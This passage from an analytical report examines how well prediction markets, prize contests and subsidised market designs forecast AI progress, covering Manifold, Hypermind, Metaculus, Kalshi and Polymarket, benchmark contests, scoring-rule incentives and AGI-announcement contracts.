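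In some questions, mr_mino asked about themselves, such as whether they would think AI had become much better at using computers. Traders are less accurate on such questions. Chen and colleagues compared the markets on outside events with 6,150 markets in which users asked about their own futures. The final prices of these personal markets had a Brier score of 0.105, against 0.049 for outside events, and were 4.4 points too high on average.

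### Accuracy on AI questions

*Are Manifold prediction markets well-calibrated?* breaks down Manifold's record by tag using a skill score, 1 − *B*/[*b*(1 − *b*)], where *B* is the average Brier score of the markets under a tag and *b* is the share that resolved "yes". A score of 1 is perfect, and 0 is no better than giving every market under the tag a probability of *b*. Many markets have more than one tag, so the rows below overlap.

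| Tag | Markets | Ended in "yes" | Skill 3 days after opening | Skill halfway | Skill 3 days before resolution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 4,215 | 31.8% | 0.165 | 0.312 | 0.637 |
| OpenAI | 1,314 | 33.6% | 0.230 | 0.402 | 0.683 |
| Technical AI timelines | 962 | 36.8% | 0.156 | 0.295 | 0.631 |
| AI safety | 464 | 24.4% | 0.109 | 0.275 | 0.656 |
| US politics | 6,146 | 35.6% | 0.253 | 0.382 | 0.671 |

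Three days after AI questions opened, the error in their prices was about a sixth lower than the error from always answering 31.8%. Halfway through, it was nearly a third lower. Raw Brier scores can mislead when comparing topics. Traders improved on the base rate slightly less for AI safety questions than for timelines questions, yet safety had the better raw score halfway through, at about 0.134 against 0.164, because most safety questions resolve "no" and are easier to score well on without any insight.

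A commenter pointed out that these results are biased because the markets were chosen by how long they lasted and how many traders they attracted, which nobody trading on the third day could know. The author agreed and decided to take the post down. Excluding markets that ended within a week removes events that happened quickly, including some that early traders had correctly forecast as "yes". This may partly explain why the post found early prices about 8 points too high. Another cause is the 6,082 markets on New Year's resolutions, only 16% of which ended in "yes". In the outside-event sample of Chen and colleagues, final prices were only 0.9 points too high.

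Brier scores for Manifold as a whole range from 0.049 (Chen and colleagues) to 0.174 (Manifold's *Calibration* page in December 2025). Most of the difference probably comes from timing, since the lower figure uses the last price before trading stopped, when the news had often settled the question. Neither score can be compared with another site's unless the questions match. *Manifold Markets isn't very good*, a critical post on the Effective Altruism Forum, compares a Manifold score of 0.168 with 0.111 for Metaculus, but acknowledges that the questions differed.

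*Predictive performance on Metaculus vs Manifold Markets* offers a fairer comparison, using 64 questions that a bot had copied from Metaculus to Manifold. Over the same periods, Manifold's average Brier score was 0.107 and Metaculus's was 0.084. Traders on Manifold could have looked up the Metaculus forecast and bet on it, so their worse score suggests that few people were correcting prices on these questions. The questions were not a random sample, though, and the results may be weak evidence about AI questions.

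Manifold reports that its calibration stops improving between 10 and 20 traders. The median market, with 12, would be at about that point. But good calibration is easy to achieve, because a market that always quoted the base rate would have it. The jailbreak question, with 15 traders, may well have had a calibrated price that gave readers very little information.

### Wrong prices and long waits

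A thin market can also stay wrong for a long time. In *How manipulable are prediction markets?* (2025), researchers placed random bets in 817 Manifold markets. Some of the resulting price changes were still visible weeks later, especially where few people traded.

Even an obvious mistake may not be worth correcting. In 2022 Astral Codex Ten found a Manifold market where a wrestler with no political experience had a 9% chance of becoming US president. A new user who bet their whole starting balance of 1,000 mana against it would have pushed the probability down to 2% and earned 35 mana after two and a half years, or about 1.4% a year.

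The problem is worse for conditional questions, because they may never pay out. The blog's author listed six books and asked whether a review of each, if he wrote it, would get more than 125 likes. All six prices were above 44%, the share of his earlier reviews that had done so. He suspected that people were buying "yes" to vote for books they wanted him to review. Nobody bet against them, since that meant tying up mana for a year in a market that he would cancel if he didn't write the review. A question on what will happen if a legislature passes a particular AI bill has the same weakness, because many bills never pass.

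Manifold offers loans to offset the problem of locked capital. According to its FAQ, every user can claim a free loan each day, worth 1–3% of the value of their open positions. The total can grow until it equals the user's equity, which is the value of those positions minus what they owe. Someone who reinvests the loans can hold two mana of bets for each one of their own, which would have raised the return on the wrestler bet from 1.4% to about 2.8% a year. But loans on any one market cannot exceed 5% of equity, so only a user with bets in at least 20 markets can borrow the full amount. Markets with ten traders or fewer do not qualify, which excludes many narrow AI questions. Questions that can never resolve to "yes", such as whether AI will kill everyone, do not qualify either.

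Paying subscribers can borrow more, at 0.03% interest a day, or about 11% a year, which is too expensive for correcting small errors. Suppose a trader is certain the answer to a one-year question is "no", and "yes" stands at 5%. A "no" share costs 95 and pays 100, a gain of 5.3%, so borrowing to buy it loses money. Borrowing is profitable only when "yes" is above about 10%, or above about 21% if the question has two and a half years to run. A trader would therefore have lost money by taking a paid loan to correct the 9% price.

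Nobody has shown that loans make long-dated prices more accurate. In 2025 a user noticed that prices still had great difficulty getting close to 100%. *Forecasting newsletter #6/2025* (2025) recounts that other users then built structured loans in mana, which led to a play-money crash like the 2008 credit crash. Early prices on long questions also remain poor. A few days after opening, markets that would last a year contained almost no information beyond the base rate.

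### Does mana go to the people who are right?

Servan-Schreiber (2026), in *Prediction markets can work without money on the line*, argues that play money works because everyone starts with the same endowment and can gain influence only by forecasting accurately. Manifold starts everyone with 1,000 mana, but it also sells mana and gives it away. Users get another 1,000 for verifying a phone number and 1,000 for referring a friend. A user who places one bet and shares one market every day collects about 10,900 mana a year in bonuses, even if every bet loses. That is seven times what all the traders besides the creator spend in the median market.

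*Manifold Markets isn't very good* lists other ways to get rich without forecasting well. Some users profited from "whalebait", markets on how the site's richest traders would spend their mana. Others gambled on credit and, if they lost, abandoned the account and opened a new one. Manifold has since limited some of these methods, for example by excluding self-referential markets and coin flips from its rankings.

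According to Astral Codex Ten, Manifold solved the problem of purchased mana by ranking users on trading profit instead of wealth. This keeps users from buying a better reputation, but the mana they buy still moves prices as much as any other mana. The argument that play money rewards skill is therefore stronger for Manifold's leaderboards than for its forecasts.

Play money does better under tighter rules. Servan-Schreiber runs Hypermind, a play-money market that hands out $5,000 a year in prizes in proportion to profits. His paper *Hypermind's Prediction Market Accuracy Is at Par With Polymarket and Kalshi* (2026) analyses 1,141 markets over twelve years and finds them about as accurate as the cash exchanges. He has an obvious interest in the result, but it fits the football comparison from 2003. Hypermind settled only about 95 markets a year, with nearly 900 trades on each, so its record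 is good evidence that play money works when many people trade on a few questions. Manifold's AI markets instead have few people trading on each of many questions.

### The experiment with cash prizes

Manifold has tried to add real money. In its first years, users could convert mana into donations to charity, but growth and revenue were weak. *Mantic Monday 5/13/24* (2024) reported that the company announced a switch to a "sweepstakes" model in May 2024. Most US states ban gambling but leave a loophole for sweepstakes. Manifold introduced a second currency, sweepcash, which users could win in selected markets and redeem for cash. They received it when they bought mana, signed up or kept up a daily betting streak.

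The company stopped issuing sweepcash in early 2025 and wound down the markets that used it. In a letter to investors that March, Manifold's chief executive gave two main reasons. When the plan began, federal regulators prohibited markets on elections and sport, and sweepstakes were a way around the ban. By 2025 those restrictions were gone, and Kalshi was better placed to benefit. More importantly, fewer people used the cash markets than the company had hoped. A second currency made the site confusing, and users associated Manifold with play money. According to the letter, sign-ups and activity rose after the shutdown for the first time in months.

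The experiment suggests that people had not come to Manifold for the chance to win cash, though the evidence comes from a company defending its decision to investors. The experiment provides little evidence about whether cash made the prices more accurate.

The letter also set a new goal of becoming the leading platform for AI forecasting, with income from recruitment and sponsored tournaments. It describes a significant share of active users as employees of firms such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Manifold's users generally accept insider trading, but an employee who bets on a secret release date there wins only mana. Compared with Polymarket, this gives employees less temptation to misuse confidential information, but also less reason to correct a wrong price.

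## Prize contests and subsidised markets on AI benchmarks

Anyone who wants a forecast on a particular AI question can pay for one by offering prizes in a contest or subsidising a market. Both methods suit questions about benchmarks, the standard sets of tasks researchers use to score AI models, because anyone can look up the scores on a given date.

### Hypermind's 2021 contest

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, commissioned a contest from the forecasting platform Hypermind. Forecasters predicted the best score any AI system would reach on four benchmarks by 30 June of each year from 2022 to 2025. Each benchmark had a $5,000 prize pool, split across the four dates with more money for the later ones. Entrants gave a probability distribution instead of a single number, so they could show how likely they thought a surprise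 was. According to Steinhardt's *AI forecasting one year in* (2022), forecasters on such platforms typically earn money under a proper scoring rule.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Forecast for June 2022 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | Competition mathematics | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU | Multiple-choice exams, up to professional level | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| CIFAR-10 (adversarial) | Recognising images altered to fool the model | 70.4% | 66.6% |
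| Something Something v2 | Recognising what happens in videos | 73.0% | 75.3% |

The results on MATH and MMLU both fell outside the range that the forecasters had considered 90% likely.

Google's Minerva model happened to set the MATH record of 50.3% on the day the question resolved. The previous record was about 7%, so if the contest had ended a day earlier, the forecast would have been nearly six points too high. No single number could have been close on both days, so a good forecast would have put most of its probability on low scores and some on a sudden jump. The forecasters put too little on a jump.

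Their MATH forecasts for later years, 21% for 2023 and 52% for 2025, were also far too low, even though prizes were larger for distant dates. The record in June 2023 was 69.6%. A Metaculus question on the same benchmark, Barnett's *What will be the best accuracy score on the MATH dataset* (2021), resolved at 94.8% on 1 January 2025, six months before the date of the 52% forecast.

### Would bigger prizes have helped?

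Between 60 and 70 people took part, so the average payout was about $80 per benchmark, or $20 per date. At that rate, someone who spent two hours on the 2022 MATH question could expect about $10 an hour. Steinhardt accepts that this may have been too little.

He also paid about $2,500 to Samotsvety, a forecasting group with a good record and a particular interest in AI, to predict the MATH score in 2026. Its members gave about a 25% chance of a score above 50.3% by then, but Minerva reached that score four years early. Eli Lifland, a well-regarded forecaster who had published his own predictions for the contest, did even worse on MATH than Hypermind's combined forecast. Hypermind's software limited how wide a distribution he could enter, but he said the result would very probably have exceeded his 95th percentile anyway.

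The second year's results give more reason to think that the Hypermind forecasters were not trying hard. In July 2022 Steinhardt publicly warned that their median for MMLU in June 2023, then 72.5%, looked too low. He estimated that combining the methods of two existing models would already give 74.2%. Hypermind's forecasts closed in mid-August, a month after he had registered his own, so forecasters had time to respond, and someone with a few hundred dollars at stake might have read the warning. OpenAI's GPT-4 then scored 86.4%, far outside Hypermind's distribution.

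But the best forecasts that year came from Metaculus, where most users compete for points. Steinhardt's *AI forecasting two years in* (2023) ranks the Metaculus crowd as equal to or slightly better than Steinhardt himself, and Hypermind last, although Hypermind's forecasters had an extra month of information. He based the ranking on only two benchmarks, and Hypermind did reasonably well on one of them, MATH. Still, the ranking suggests that Hypermind needed forecasters who followed AI closely more than it needed money.

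Small prizes have worked elsewhere when the right people took part. A year before Covid-19 appeared, Hypermind ran a contest on infectious disease outbreaks for the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, with a few thousand dollars in prizes. The university recruited 500 public-health professionals to forecast alongside dozens of Hypermind's best regular forecasters. According to Servan-Schreiber, who runs Hypermind, the project's leader later told Congress that the group typically predicted outcomes correctly about three weeks in advance.

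Bigger prizes could also attract people who already know the answer. One participant in the AI contest said he had not forecast on the MMLU question because he had learned GPT-4's result many months before the public. If a larger prize had changed his mind, the forecast would have improved, but he would have betrayed whoever told him the result in confidence.

### Better forecasts for 2025

Questions that take longer to resolve are a practical problem for contests, because the organisers want to award the prizes before all the results are in. Each round of Metaculus' *Forecasting AI Progress* (2020), a prize tournament, included questions that would resolve only after the organisers had judged the round and paid the winners. These questions usually ran for more than two years. Open Philanthropy (2023), a large funder of AI safety research, reviewed 111 of the tournament's questions and found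 that 69 had resolved unambiguously by June 2023.

Its review also cites a July 2021 analysis of 64 resolved AI questions, which found weak evidence that forecasters expected progress to be *faster* than it was. Correcting for that bias in Steinhardt's contest a month later would have made a forecaster's MATH prediction worse.

Forecasters did much better on benchmarks in 2025. Around the start of the year, AI Digest, a website that explains AI progress, asked people to predict year-end scores, and 421 responded. The site ranked respondents by accuracy. The table shows the median forecasts and the results, from Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*. The first column of scores includes those of o3, a model OpenAI announced shortly before the survey.

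| Benchmark | What it tests | Best score at the start | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | Machine learning research problems (human experts = 1) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fixing faults in real software | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench | Cybersecurity competitions | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld | Simple tasks on a computer | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | Very hard mathematics | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |

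Two medians were almost exactly right and one was too high, so the forecasters no longer had a strong general tendency to underestimate scores. They missed the Cybench score by 20 points. Some had assumed that AI companies would avoid publishing high cybersecurity scores because these might invite scrutiny.

Nearly three quarters of the respondents reported professional or academic experience in AI, which fits the idea that the Hypermind crowd lacked knowledge of the field. But the respondents had also seen several years of rapid progress that forecasters in 2021 had not, so the survey can't separate the effect of expertise from that of better data. Medians also don't show whether the respondents avoided the main failure of 2021, which was allowing too little room for surprises.

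The respondents did worse on questions without a steady series of scores to extrapolate. They expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to reach $16 billion in combined annualised revenue, but the actual figure was $30.4 billion. They gave a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of its models' chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks from medium to high, which it did.

Manifold briefly ran a market with cash prizes on the same FrontierMath question, *What will be the best performance on FrontierMath by December 31st 2025*. It apparently drew 14 traders. They gave a 38% chance to a score of 65% or more, and only 12% to the range from 40% to 45%, which contained the actual result. The cash prizes didn't attract many traders in this case, though one small market proves little.

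### Why prizes for the winner reward exaggeration

Many contests pay only the top few entrants. A single large prize attracts more publicity than hundreds of small payments and is easier to administer. Netflix, for example, drew attention by offering $1 million to whoever could best predict how users would rate films. But such prizes make entrants want to finish first, and an honest forecast may not be the best way to do that.

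*Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues, 2021) gives an example with two forecasters. Suppose Anna and Ben compete for one prize on whether any model will pass a certain score by June. Anna believes the chance is 80%, and she knows that Ben will report 90%. If she reports 80%, she beats him only if no model passes, which she thinks has a 20% chance. If she reports 95%, she beats him if a model does pass, which she thinks has an 80% chance. Her expected Brier score gets worse, from 0.16 to about 0.18, but her chance of winning the prize quadruples. Ben can make the same calculation and report 99%.

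Entrants who predict a score instead of a probability have a similar problem. Suppose three people all think that every result from 0% to 100% is equally likely, and the closest guess wins. If they all answer 50%, each wins a third of the time. If one answers 49% instead, they win almost half the time, because their guess is closest to any result below 49%. The organiser would then think the entrants disagree when they don't.

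Andrew Landgraf won a 2017 college basketball forecasting contest run by Kaggle, a site for machine learning competitions. He told Kaggle that he had modelled his rivals' likely entries as well as the games, and then searched for the submission most likely to finish in the top five.

Exaggeration may harm the crowd's forecast less than it harms any individual's. Witkowski and colleagues cite a theoretical model in which a plain average of exaggerated forecasts is more accurate than a plain average of honest ones. This can happen because averaging often pulls a forecast too close to 50%, and exaggeration offsets that pull. But an organiser can also correct for it after collecting honest forecasts, and the best methods for doing so consistently beat a plain average. If entrants exaggerate, the organiser has to guess how much each of them did so.

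Metaculus awards prize money that rises with the square of an entrant's total score, a compromise between paying everyone in proportion to their score and paying only the winner. In one of its tournaments for AI forecasting systems, the winner scored 47% more than the runner-up and received more than twice as much money ($9,658 against $4,477). Squaring gives entrants some reason to gamble, because a guaranteed score of 2,000 squares to 4 million, while a coin toss between 1,000 and 3,000 averages 5 million after squaring. There is less to gain from gambling when a tournament has many independent questions, because good and bad luck largely cancel out.

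### Awarding the prize by lottery

Witkowski and colleagues prove that a single-prize contest cannot always make honest forecasting strictly the best strategy if it picks the winner without randomness. They propose picking the winner by lottery, with better odds for more accurate forecasters.

Let *R* be an entrant's accuracy on a question, measured as 1 minus the Brier score, so that it runs from 0 to 1. With *n* entrants, entrant *i* wins with probability

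1/*n* + (1/*n*) × (*R*ᵢ − the average *R* of the other entrants).

Everyone starts with an equal chance of winning, which rises if they score better than the others and falls if they score worse. The chances always add up to 1. Anna's report affects only her own *R*, and the Brier score is proper, so she maximises her chance by reporting what she believes. If Ben reports 90%, her chances are as follows.

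| Anna's report (belief: 80%) | Her chance if a model passes | Her chance if none does | Her overall chance, as she sees it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 48.5% | 58.5% | 50.5% |
| 95% | 50.4% | 45.4% | 49.4% |
| 100% | 50.5% | 40.5% | 48.5% |

Anna now does best by reporting honestly, but only by a small margin, which shrinks as more people enter. With 65 entrants, about as many as Steinhardt had, reporting 95% instead of 80% would lower her chance of winning by 0.035 percentage points, and her expected winnings from a $5,000 prize by $1.73. No entrant's chance of winning can exceed 2/*n*, so even a perfect forecaster among 65 would win at most 3.1% of the time, and the choice of winner would be close to random.

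For contests with many questions, the paper proposes holding a separate lottery on each question and giving the prize to whoever wins the most lotteries. Luck matters less as the number of questions grows, and if the questions are independent, the most accurate forecaster's chance of winning approaches 100%. Entrants still do best by forecasting honestly, as long as learning the answer to one question would not change their forecast on another.

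Benchmark questions violate this condition because a single new model can raise several scores at once. Anyone who had learned in advance that the MATH score would jump to 50% in June 2022 would surely have raised their forecast for MMLU too. The organiser could instead draw one question at random and hold the lottery on that question alone. Forecasters would then have an incentive to report their true beliefs even when the questions are related, but the winner would again be decided largely by chance.

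The method also cannot use the logarithmic score, because a lottery needs a score with a minimum and a maximum. It can use rules such as the Brier score, but the Brier score barely distinguishes a 2% chance from a 0.1% chance, so an organiser who wants careful forecasts of unlikely events would need another scheme.

### Paying people to correct a price

Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, designed a scheme that pays everyone who improves a forecast. His paper *Combinatorial Information Market Design* (2003) starts from the case in which one person knows something about a question and everyone else knows they have no information about it. An ordinary market cannot obtain this person's information, because nobody sensible will take the other side of the bet. A scoring rule can, but if fifty people give different forecasts, the sponsor has to pay all of them and then decide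 how to combine their answers.

Hanson's solution is to let people share one scoring rule in turn. The sponsor posts an opening forecast, and anyone may replace the current forecast with their own. When the question resolves, each person receives the score of their forecast minus the score of the one they replaced. They cannot change the earlier forecast, so they do best by reporting what they believe. Each person in effect pays off the one before, so the sponsor pays only for the improvement from the first forecast to the last, however many people take part.

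The version that uses the logarithmic score, the logarithmic market scoring rule, works like a market with an automated market maker. Traders buy shares that pay $1 if a given answer proves correct. If *q*ᵢ is the number of shares sold so far on answer *i*, the program keeps a running total

*C*(*q*) = *b* ln(Σ exp(*q*ᵢ/*b*)).

A trade costs the value of *C* after it minus the value before it. The price of answer *i* is exp(*q*ᵢ/*b*) divided by the sum of the same expression over all answers, so the prices always add up to $1. The sponsor chooses *b*. With a larger *b*, traders must buy more shares to move the price, and they earn more for moving it correctly.

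On a yes/no question with *b* = $1,000 that opens at 50%, a trader who believes the chance of "yes" is 80% buys "yes" shares until the price reaches 80 cents. That takes 1,386 shares and costs $916, an average of 66 cents each. If the answer is "yes", the trader collects $1,386, a profit of $470. If it is "no", the trader loses the $916. By the trader's own estimate, the expected profit is 0.8 × $470 − 0.2 × $916, or about $193.

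If another trader then moves the price from 80% to 90% and the answer is "yes", that trader makes $118, bringing the sponsor's total loss to $588. *LOPMM* (Moshrefi, Rana and Viswanath, 2026) gives the general formula: the sponsor loses *b* times the natural logarithm of the ratio of the correct answer's closing price to its opening price. The sponsor therefore makes money if traders push that price down. The closing price cannot exceed $1, so with *n* answers that start out equally likely, the sponsor can lose at most *b* ln *n*. That is $693 for a yes/no question and $1,792 for a question with six possible ranges, like Manifold's on FrontierMath.

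### Unlikely events cost more and pay less

The scheme pays much less for improving forecasts of unlikely events. The table assumes *b* = $1,000 and a trader who believes the new price is correct.

| Price moves from | Profit if "yes" | Loss if "no" | Expected profit | Sponsor's maximum loss, if the market opened at the first price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% to 80% | $470 | $916 | $193 | $693 |
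| 50% to 60% | $182 | $223 | $20 | $693 |
| 5% to 10% | $693 | $54 | $21 | $2,996 |
| 1% to 2% | $693 | $10 | $4 | $4,605 |

Raising the forecast for an event from 5% to 10% may take weeks of research and could matter a great deal to the forecast's readers, but it earns a trader only about as much as moving a question from 50% to 60%. To pay $193 for it, the sponsor would have to raise *b* to about $9,300 and accept a possible loss of $28,000.

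The maximum loss overstates the problem, because the sponsor loses that much only if the unlikely event happens. If the sponsor's opening forecast of 5% is right and traders eventually work out the answer for certain, the sponsor loses $199 on average at *b* = $1,000. The $21 is about a tenth of that, compared with more than a quarter of the corresponding average loss for the move from 50% to 80%, so the sponsor gets less for its money on unlikely events by either measure.

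The logarithmic rule does pay well for certainty. At the same *b*, someone who knows that an event priced at 1% will happen, such as an employee with a secret test result, could make nearly $4,600 in a minute.

People who can trade more than once may also gain by waiting, like the expert with two clues in Ban's example. With the logarithmic rule and normally distributed information, traders gain by waiting when their information is strongly correlated, while with the Brier score they always do. Ban proposes making the same forecast earn less the later it arrives, which leads traders to report honestly and promptly again unless their information is perfectly correlated. This might be useful to a sponsor of benchmark questions, because forecasters would otherwise have good reason to wait for the next model.

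### Questions that move together

Benchmark scores rise together, which is a difficulty for lotteries but can be an advantage in a subsidised market. If a sponsor asks whether models will pass a certain score on each of four benchmarks, there are 16 possible combinations of answers. The sponsor can use Hanson's rule to run one market over all 16. At *b* = $1,000, the sponsor's maximum loss would be $2,773, the same total as for four separate yes/no markets. Traders could also bet on combinations, such as a jump in mathematics without one in cybersecurity.

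The computation is difficult because the number of combinations doubles with every question added. Separate markets for each combination are easier to run, but their operator pays for the same information repeatedly. Moshrefi and colleagues propose linked markets, in which a trade on one question also changes the prices of combinations that include it. They replayed real trades from 83 basketball games on Kalshi through both designs. The separate markets lost $174,050, while the linked ones made $31. Linking might also save money on AI questions, because one model release often changes scores on several benchmarks at once, but nobody knows whether it would save as much.

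### Who pays for such markets?

Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues (2024), in *Crowd Prediction Systems*, used data from a multi-year geopolitical forecasting tournament to compare markets with team polls, in which groups discuss questions and state probabilities, which a formula then combines. Small crowds of elite forecasters beat larger ordinary crowds under both systems, but the difference between markets and polls was not statistically significant. Markets using Hanson's rule were more accurate than markets where each trade needed another trader to take the other side, especially on questions with little trading. Most AI questions attract little trading, so this last result is a good argument for a subsidy, but the advantage of elite crowds is also an argument for spending some of the money on choosing forecasters.

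The US intelligence community's research agency, IARPA, funded two markets based on Hanson's approach. *Bayes Net Based Combinatorial Prediction Markets* (Hanson, Twardy and colleagues, 2016) describes DAGGRE, which covered foreign affairs from 2011 to 2013 and had about 300 users a month, and SciCast, its successor for science and technology. DAGGRE had $3,000 a month to spend on users but did not pay them for accuracy, so it tested Hanson's arithmetic but not whether his cash incentives would attract experts. Before SciCast opened, the plan was to pay its users nothing.

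Kalshi and Polymarket cannot simply adopt the scheme because, as Moshrefi and colleagues note, federal regulation bars them from taking a side in any trade. The exchanges have instead paid outside traders to keep offers to buy and sell open near the current price. These payments don't depend on whether the price is accurate, but they can still help an informed forecaster by narrowing the spread. If 10% of traders are insiders and the odds are even, a market maker needs a margin of 5 cents per trade to break even, so a payment of that size could close the spread completely. Unlike the loss under Hanson's rule, the total cost has no upper limit, because it grows with every trade.

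An exchange also has a commercial reason to subsidise markets where it expects heavy trading, while a sponsor who wants information would subsidise questions that other people ignore. Contests are the clearest examples of sponsors buying forecasts about AI. Open Philanthropy, for example, agreed to pay Hypermind $121,124 to run a tournament with Metaculus on computing hardware, benchmarks, research trends and the economics of AI.

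Steinhardt could have spent his prize money on subsidised markets. His $5,000 per benchmark averages $1,250 per date, enough to run a market with six possible ranges at a *b* of about $700. If traders had given only a 5% chance to the range that included a MATH score of 50%, a careful forecaster who raised it to 10% would have expected to earn about $14, less than the $20 that the contest paid its average entrant. Somebody at Google who knew about Minerva and raised it to 99% would have made about $2,080.

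## Cash contracts and points-scored questions on when AGI will arrive

Steinhardt's benchmark contest gave forecasters an answer every June, but a question about when AGI will arrive may have no answer for decades, and even then people may disagree about it. Kalshi and Polymarket get around the disagreement by taking bets on what OpenAI will announce, while Metaculus lists tests that an AI system must pass. Neither approach gives people much reason to work on a forecast now. Traders could earn a return on their money elsewhere, and Metaculus's scoring rules reduce the points for an early AGI to almost nothing.

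### Betting on an announcement

Kalshi's contracts on when OpenAI will achieve AGI settle based on whether OpenAI announces that it has, and under the rules OpenAI is the source that verifies the outcome. In April 2026, according to Solflare's *When will OpenAI achieve AGI?*, traders put the chance at 15% before 2027, 26% before 2028 and 44% before 2030.

Polymarket has run a similar contract for each year since 2024. Under the rules in Struct's *OpenAI announces it has achieved AGI before 2027*, "yes" wins if OpenAI or an official representative announces by 31 December 2026 that the company has created an AGI. Polymarket will look first at what OpenAI publishes, but also at "a consensus of credible reporting". Neither exchange defines AGI. Traders could argue over whether an executive's claim in an interview counts as an announcement, but they don't have to argue over whether the claim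 is true.

The price consequently combines three separate judgements. Let *A* be the chance that OpenAI builds AGI before the deadline, *s* the chance that it announces this in time if it does, and *f* the chance that it announces AGI without having built it. The chance of "yes" is then

*A* × *s* + (1 − *A*) × *f*.

Suppose one trader thinks *A* is 30%, *s* is 70% and *f* is 7%. Another thinks *A* is only 10%, but puts *s* at 80% and *f* at 20% because they think OpenAI likes publicity. Both arrive at 26%, Kalshi's price for an announcement before 2028, although the first trader thinks AGI is three times as likely. So nobody can work out *A* from the price without knowing how traders expect OpenAI to behave.

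In October 2025 OpenAI agreed with Microsoft, its largest partner, that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI, and some of Microsoft's rights depended on the panel's verdict. OpenAI might therefore delay or hurry an announcement for reasons largely unrelated to what its models can do. The managers who would make that decision know the most about it, but the exchanges' rules bar them from trading.

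Interest in these contracts has fallen. The 2024 version drew $907,000, according to Accrue's *OpenAI announces it has achieved AGI in 2024?*, and the 2025 version drew $358,000 from 1,000 traders, according to Struct's *OpenAI announces it has achieved AGI in 2025*. By June 2026, with half a year left to run, the current one had drawn $78,000 from 504 traders. By comparison, Polymarket's contract on which company would lead the Arena leaderboard at the end of that month drew $22.3 million. Thin trading matters more here than on a weekly contract, because Schwarz found in Asterisk that, among markets lasting 90 days or more, those with heavier trading tended to be more accurate.

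### What it costs to wait

A trader who is right about AGI may still have no reason to correct the price. Suppose a contract resolves in five years, the true chance of "yes" is 5%, and traders want a return of 5% a year on their money. A dollar invested at 5% grows to $1.276 in five years. A "yes" share is worth 5 cents on average at the end, so traders will pay at most 5/1.276, or 3.9 cents, for it now. A "no" share is worth 95 cents on average, so they will pay at most 74.4 cents.

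Buying "no" at 74.4 cents is the same as betting against a "yes" price of 25.6 cents. If "yes" trades between 3.9 and 25.6 cents, traders who know that the true chance is 5% can't earn their 5% a year by holding either side until the end. A price of 20 cents could therefore persist even if every trader knew it was four times too high.

An exchange can narrow the range by paying interest on the money traders have tied up. Suppose it pays 4% of the stake each year, and traders reinvest those payments at 5%. The interest is worth 22.1% of the stake after five years, so the most they will pay for a share is its average final value divided by 1.055 (1.276 − 0.221). They will now pay at most 4.7 cents for "yes" and 90 cents for "no", so a "yes" price above 10 cents will attract sellers. The table repeats the calculation for other horizons.

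| Years until the contract resolves | Range of "yes" prices nobody corrects, no interest | The same range if the exchange pays 4% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.8–9.5 cents | 5.0–5.9 cents |
| 3 | 4.3–17.9 cents | 4.8–7.9 cents |
| 5 | 3.9–25.6 cents | 4.7–10.0 cents |
| 10 | 3.1–41.7 cents | 4.4–15.6 cents |

For an unlikely event, nearly all of the price range lies above the true chance. Long contracts can therefore easily overstate the chance of an unlikely AI milestone, but they seldom understate it by much. For an event with a true chance of 50%, the price is as likely to be too high as too low, and the five-year range without interest runs from 39 to 61 cents.

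In 2024, Kalshi began paying about 4% a year on cash and open positions. Polymarket followed in 2025 with a 4% "holding reward", but only on selected long-dated contracts, most of them political. Both companies can change their rates. Manifold, which uses play money, addresses the same problem with loans.

The interest greatly narrows the range of beliefs consistent with Kalshi's 44-cent price for an announcement before 2030. With 3.7 years to go and no interest, traders who wanted a 5% annual return would have had no reason to trade at that price if they put the probability anywhere from 33% to 53%. With 4% interest, the range shrinks to 42% to 46%. The 15-cent contract for 2026 had under nine months left, so even without interest the range was only 12% to 15.5%.

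These calculations assume that everyone wants the same return, which is especially doubtful for AGI. People who expect AGI soon may think that shares in chip makers will earn 15% a year or more. Someone who wants 15% and believes there is a 40% chance of "yes" in five years will pay no more than 20 cents for the contract. So the traders with the most reason to push the price up also have the most reason to invest elsewhere, even with 4% interest.

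But traders don't have to hold a contract until it resolves. If "yes" costs 20 cents when the true chance is 5%, a trader who buys "no" at 80 cents and waits five years for an average payout of 95 cents earns about 3.5% a year, which is too little to make the trade worthwhile. If "yes" falls to 15 cents within a year, though, the trader can sell the "no" share for 85 cents and make 6.25%. Correcting a price is therefore profitable if other traders will soon correct it too. Similarly, someone who thinks AGI is far away may buy "yes" before an impressive model release and sell to excited newcomers afterwards. Short-term trading can therefore move the price towards the truth or away from it, depending on what traders expect each other to do.

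People will give up a little money to avoid even a short wait. On Polymarket's 2025 contract, Struct lists a trader who sold 1,750 "no" shares at 99.9 cents, apparently giving up $1.75 to collect about $1,748 without waiting for the settlement. Astral Codex Ten considers a much longer wait, an even-odds bet that pays out in 2121. Winning would double your money in a century, while the stock market could easily return 10,000% in that time.

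### Metaculus's tests for AGI

Metaculus, where users stake no money, has two main questions on the arrival of AGI. The easier one asks about a "weakly general" system, which must, among other things, solve the mathematics section of the SAT, an American university entrance exam, from a picture and explore all 24 rooms of the video game Montezuma's Revenge, as The Decoder explains. The harder one asks about the first "general AI system" and sets four tests, most of which appear in Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus Question*:

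- Hold a two-hour conversation, with text, images and audio, in which judges try hard to expose the machine.
- Direct suitable robotic equipment to assemble a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari, or something equivalent, from instructions written for people.
- Average at least 90% on the MMLU exams, which were also in Steinhardt's contest.
- Solve interview-level programming problems at the first attempt.

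One unified system must be able to do all four. A single demonstration is enough for the conversation and the car, and Metaculus's administrators judge whether the conversation was a well-designed test.

Passing these tests is much stronger evidence of what a system can do than an announcement by OpenAI. But the question resolves only when a system has passed all four, so forecasters are really predicting when the last test will be passed. Models passed the exam long ago. If the robotics test is the last to be passed, AI might be able to do most office work years before the question resolves. A system might also pass all four tests and still fail at ordinary jobs, because each test takes hours at most and many jobs require someone to keep a project going for months. Somebody also has to run the tests, and AI companies may see no commercial reason to do so.

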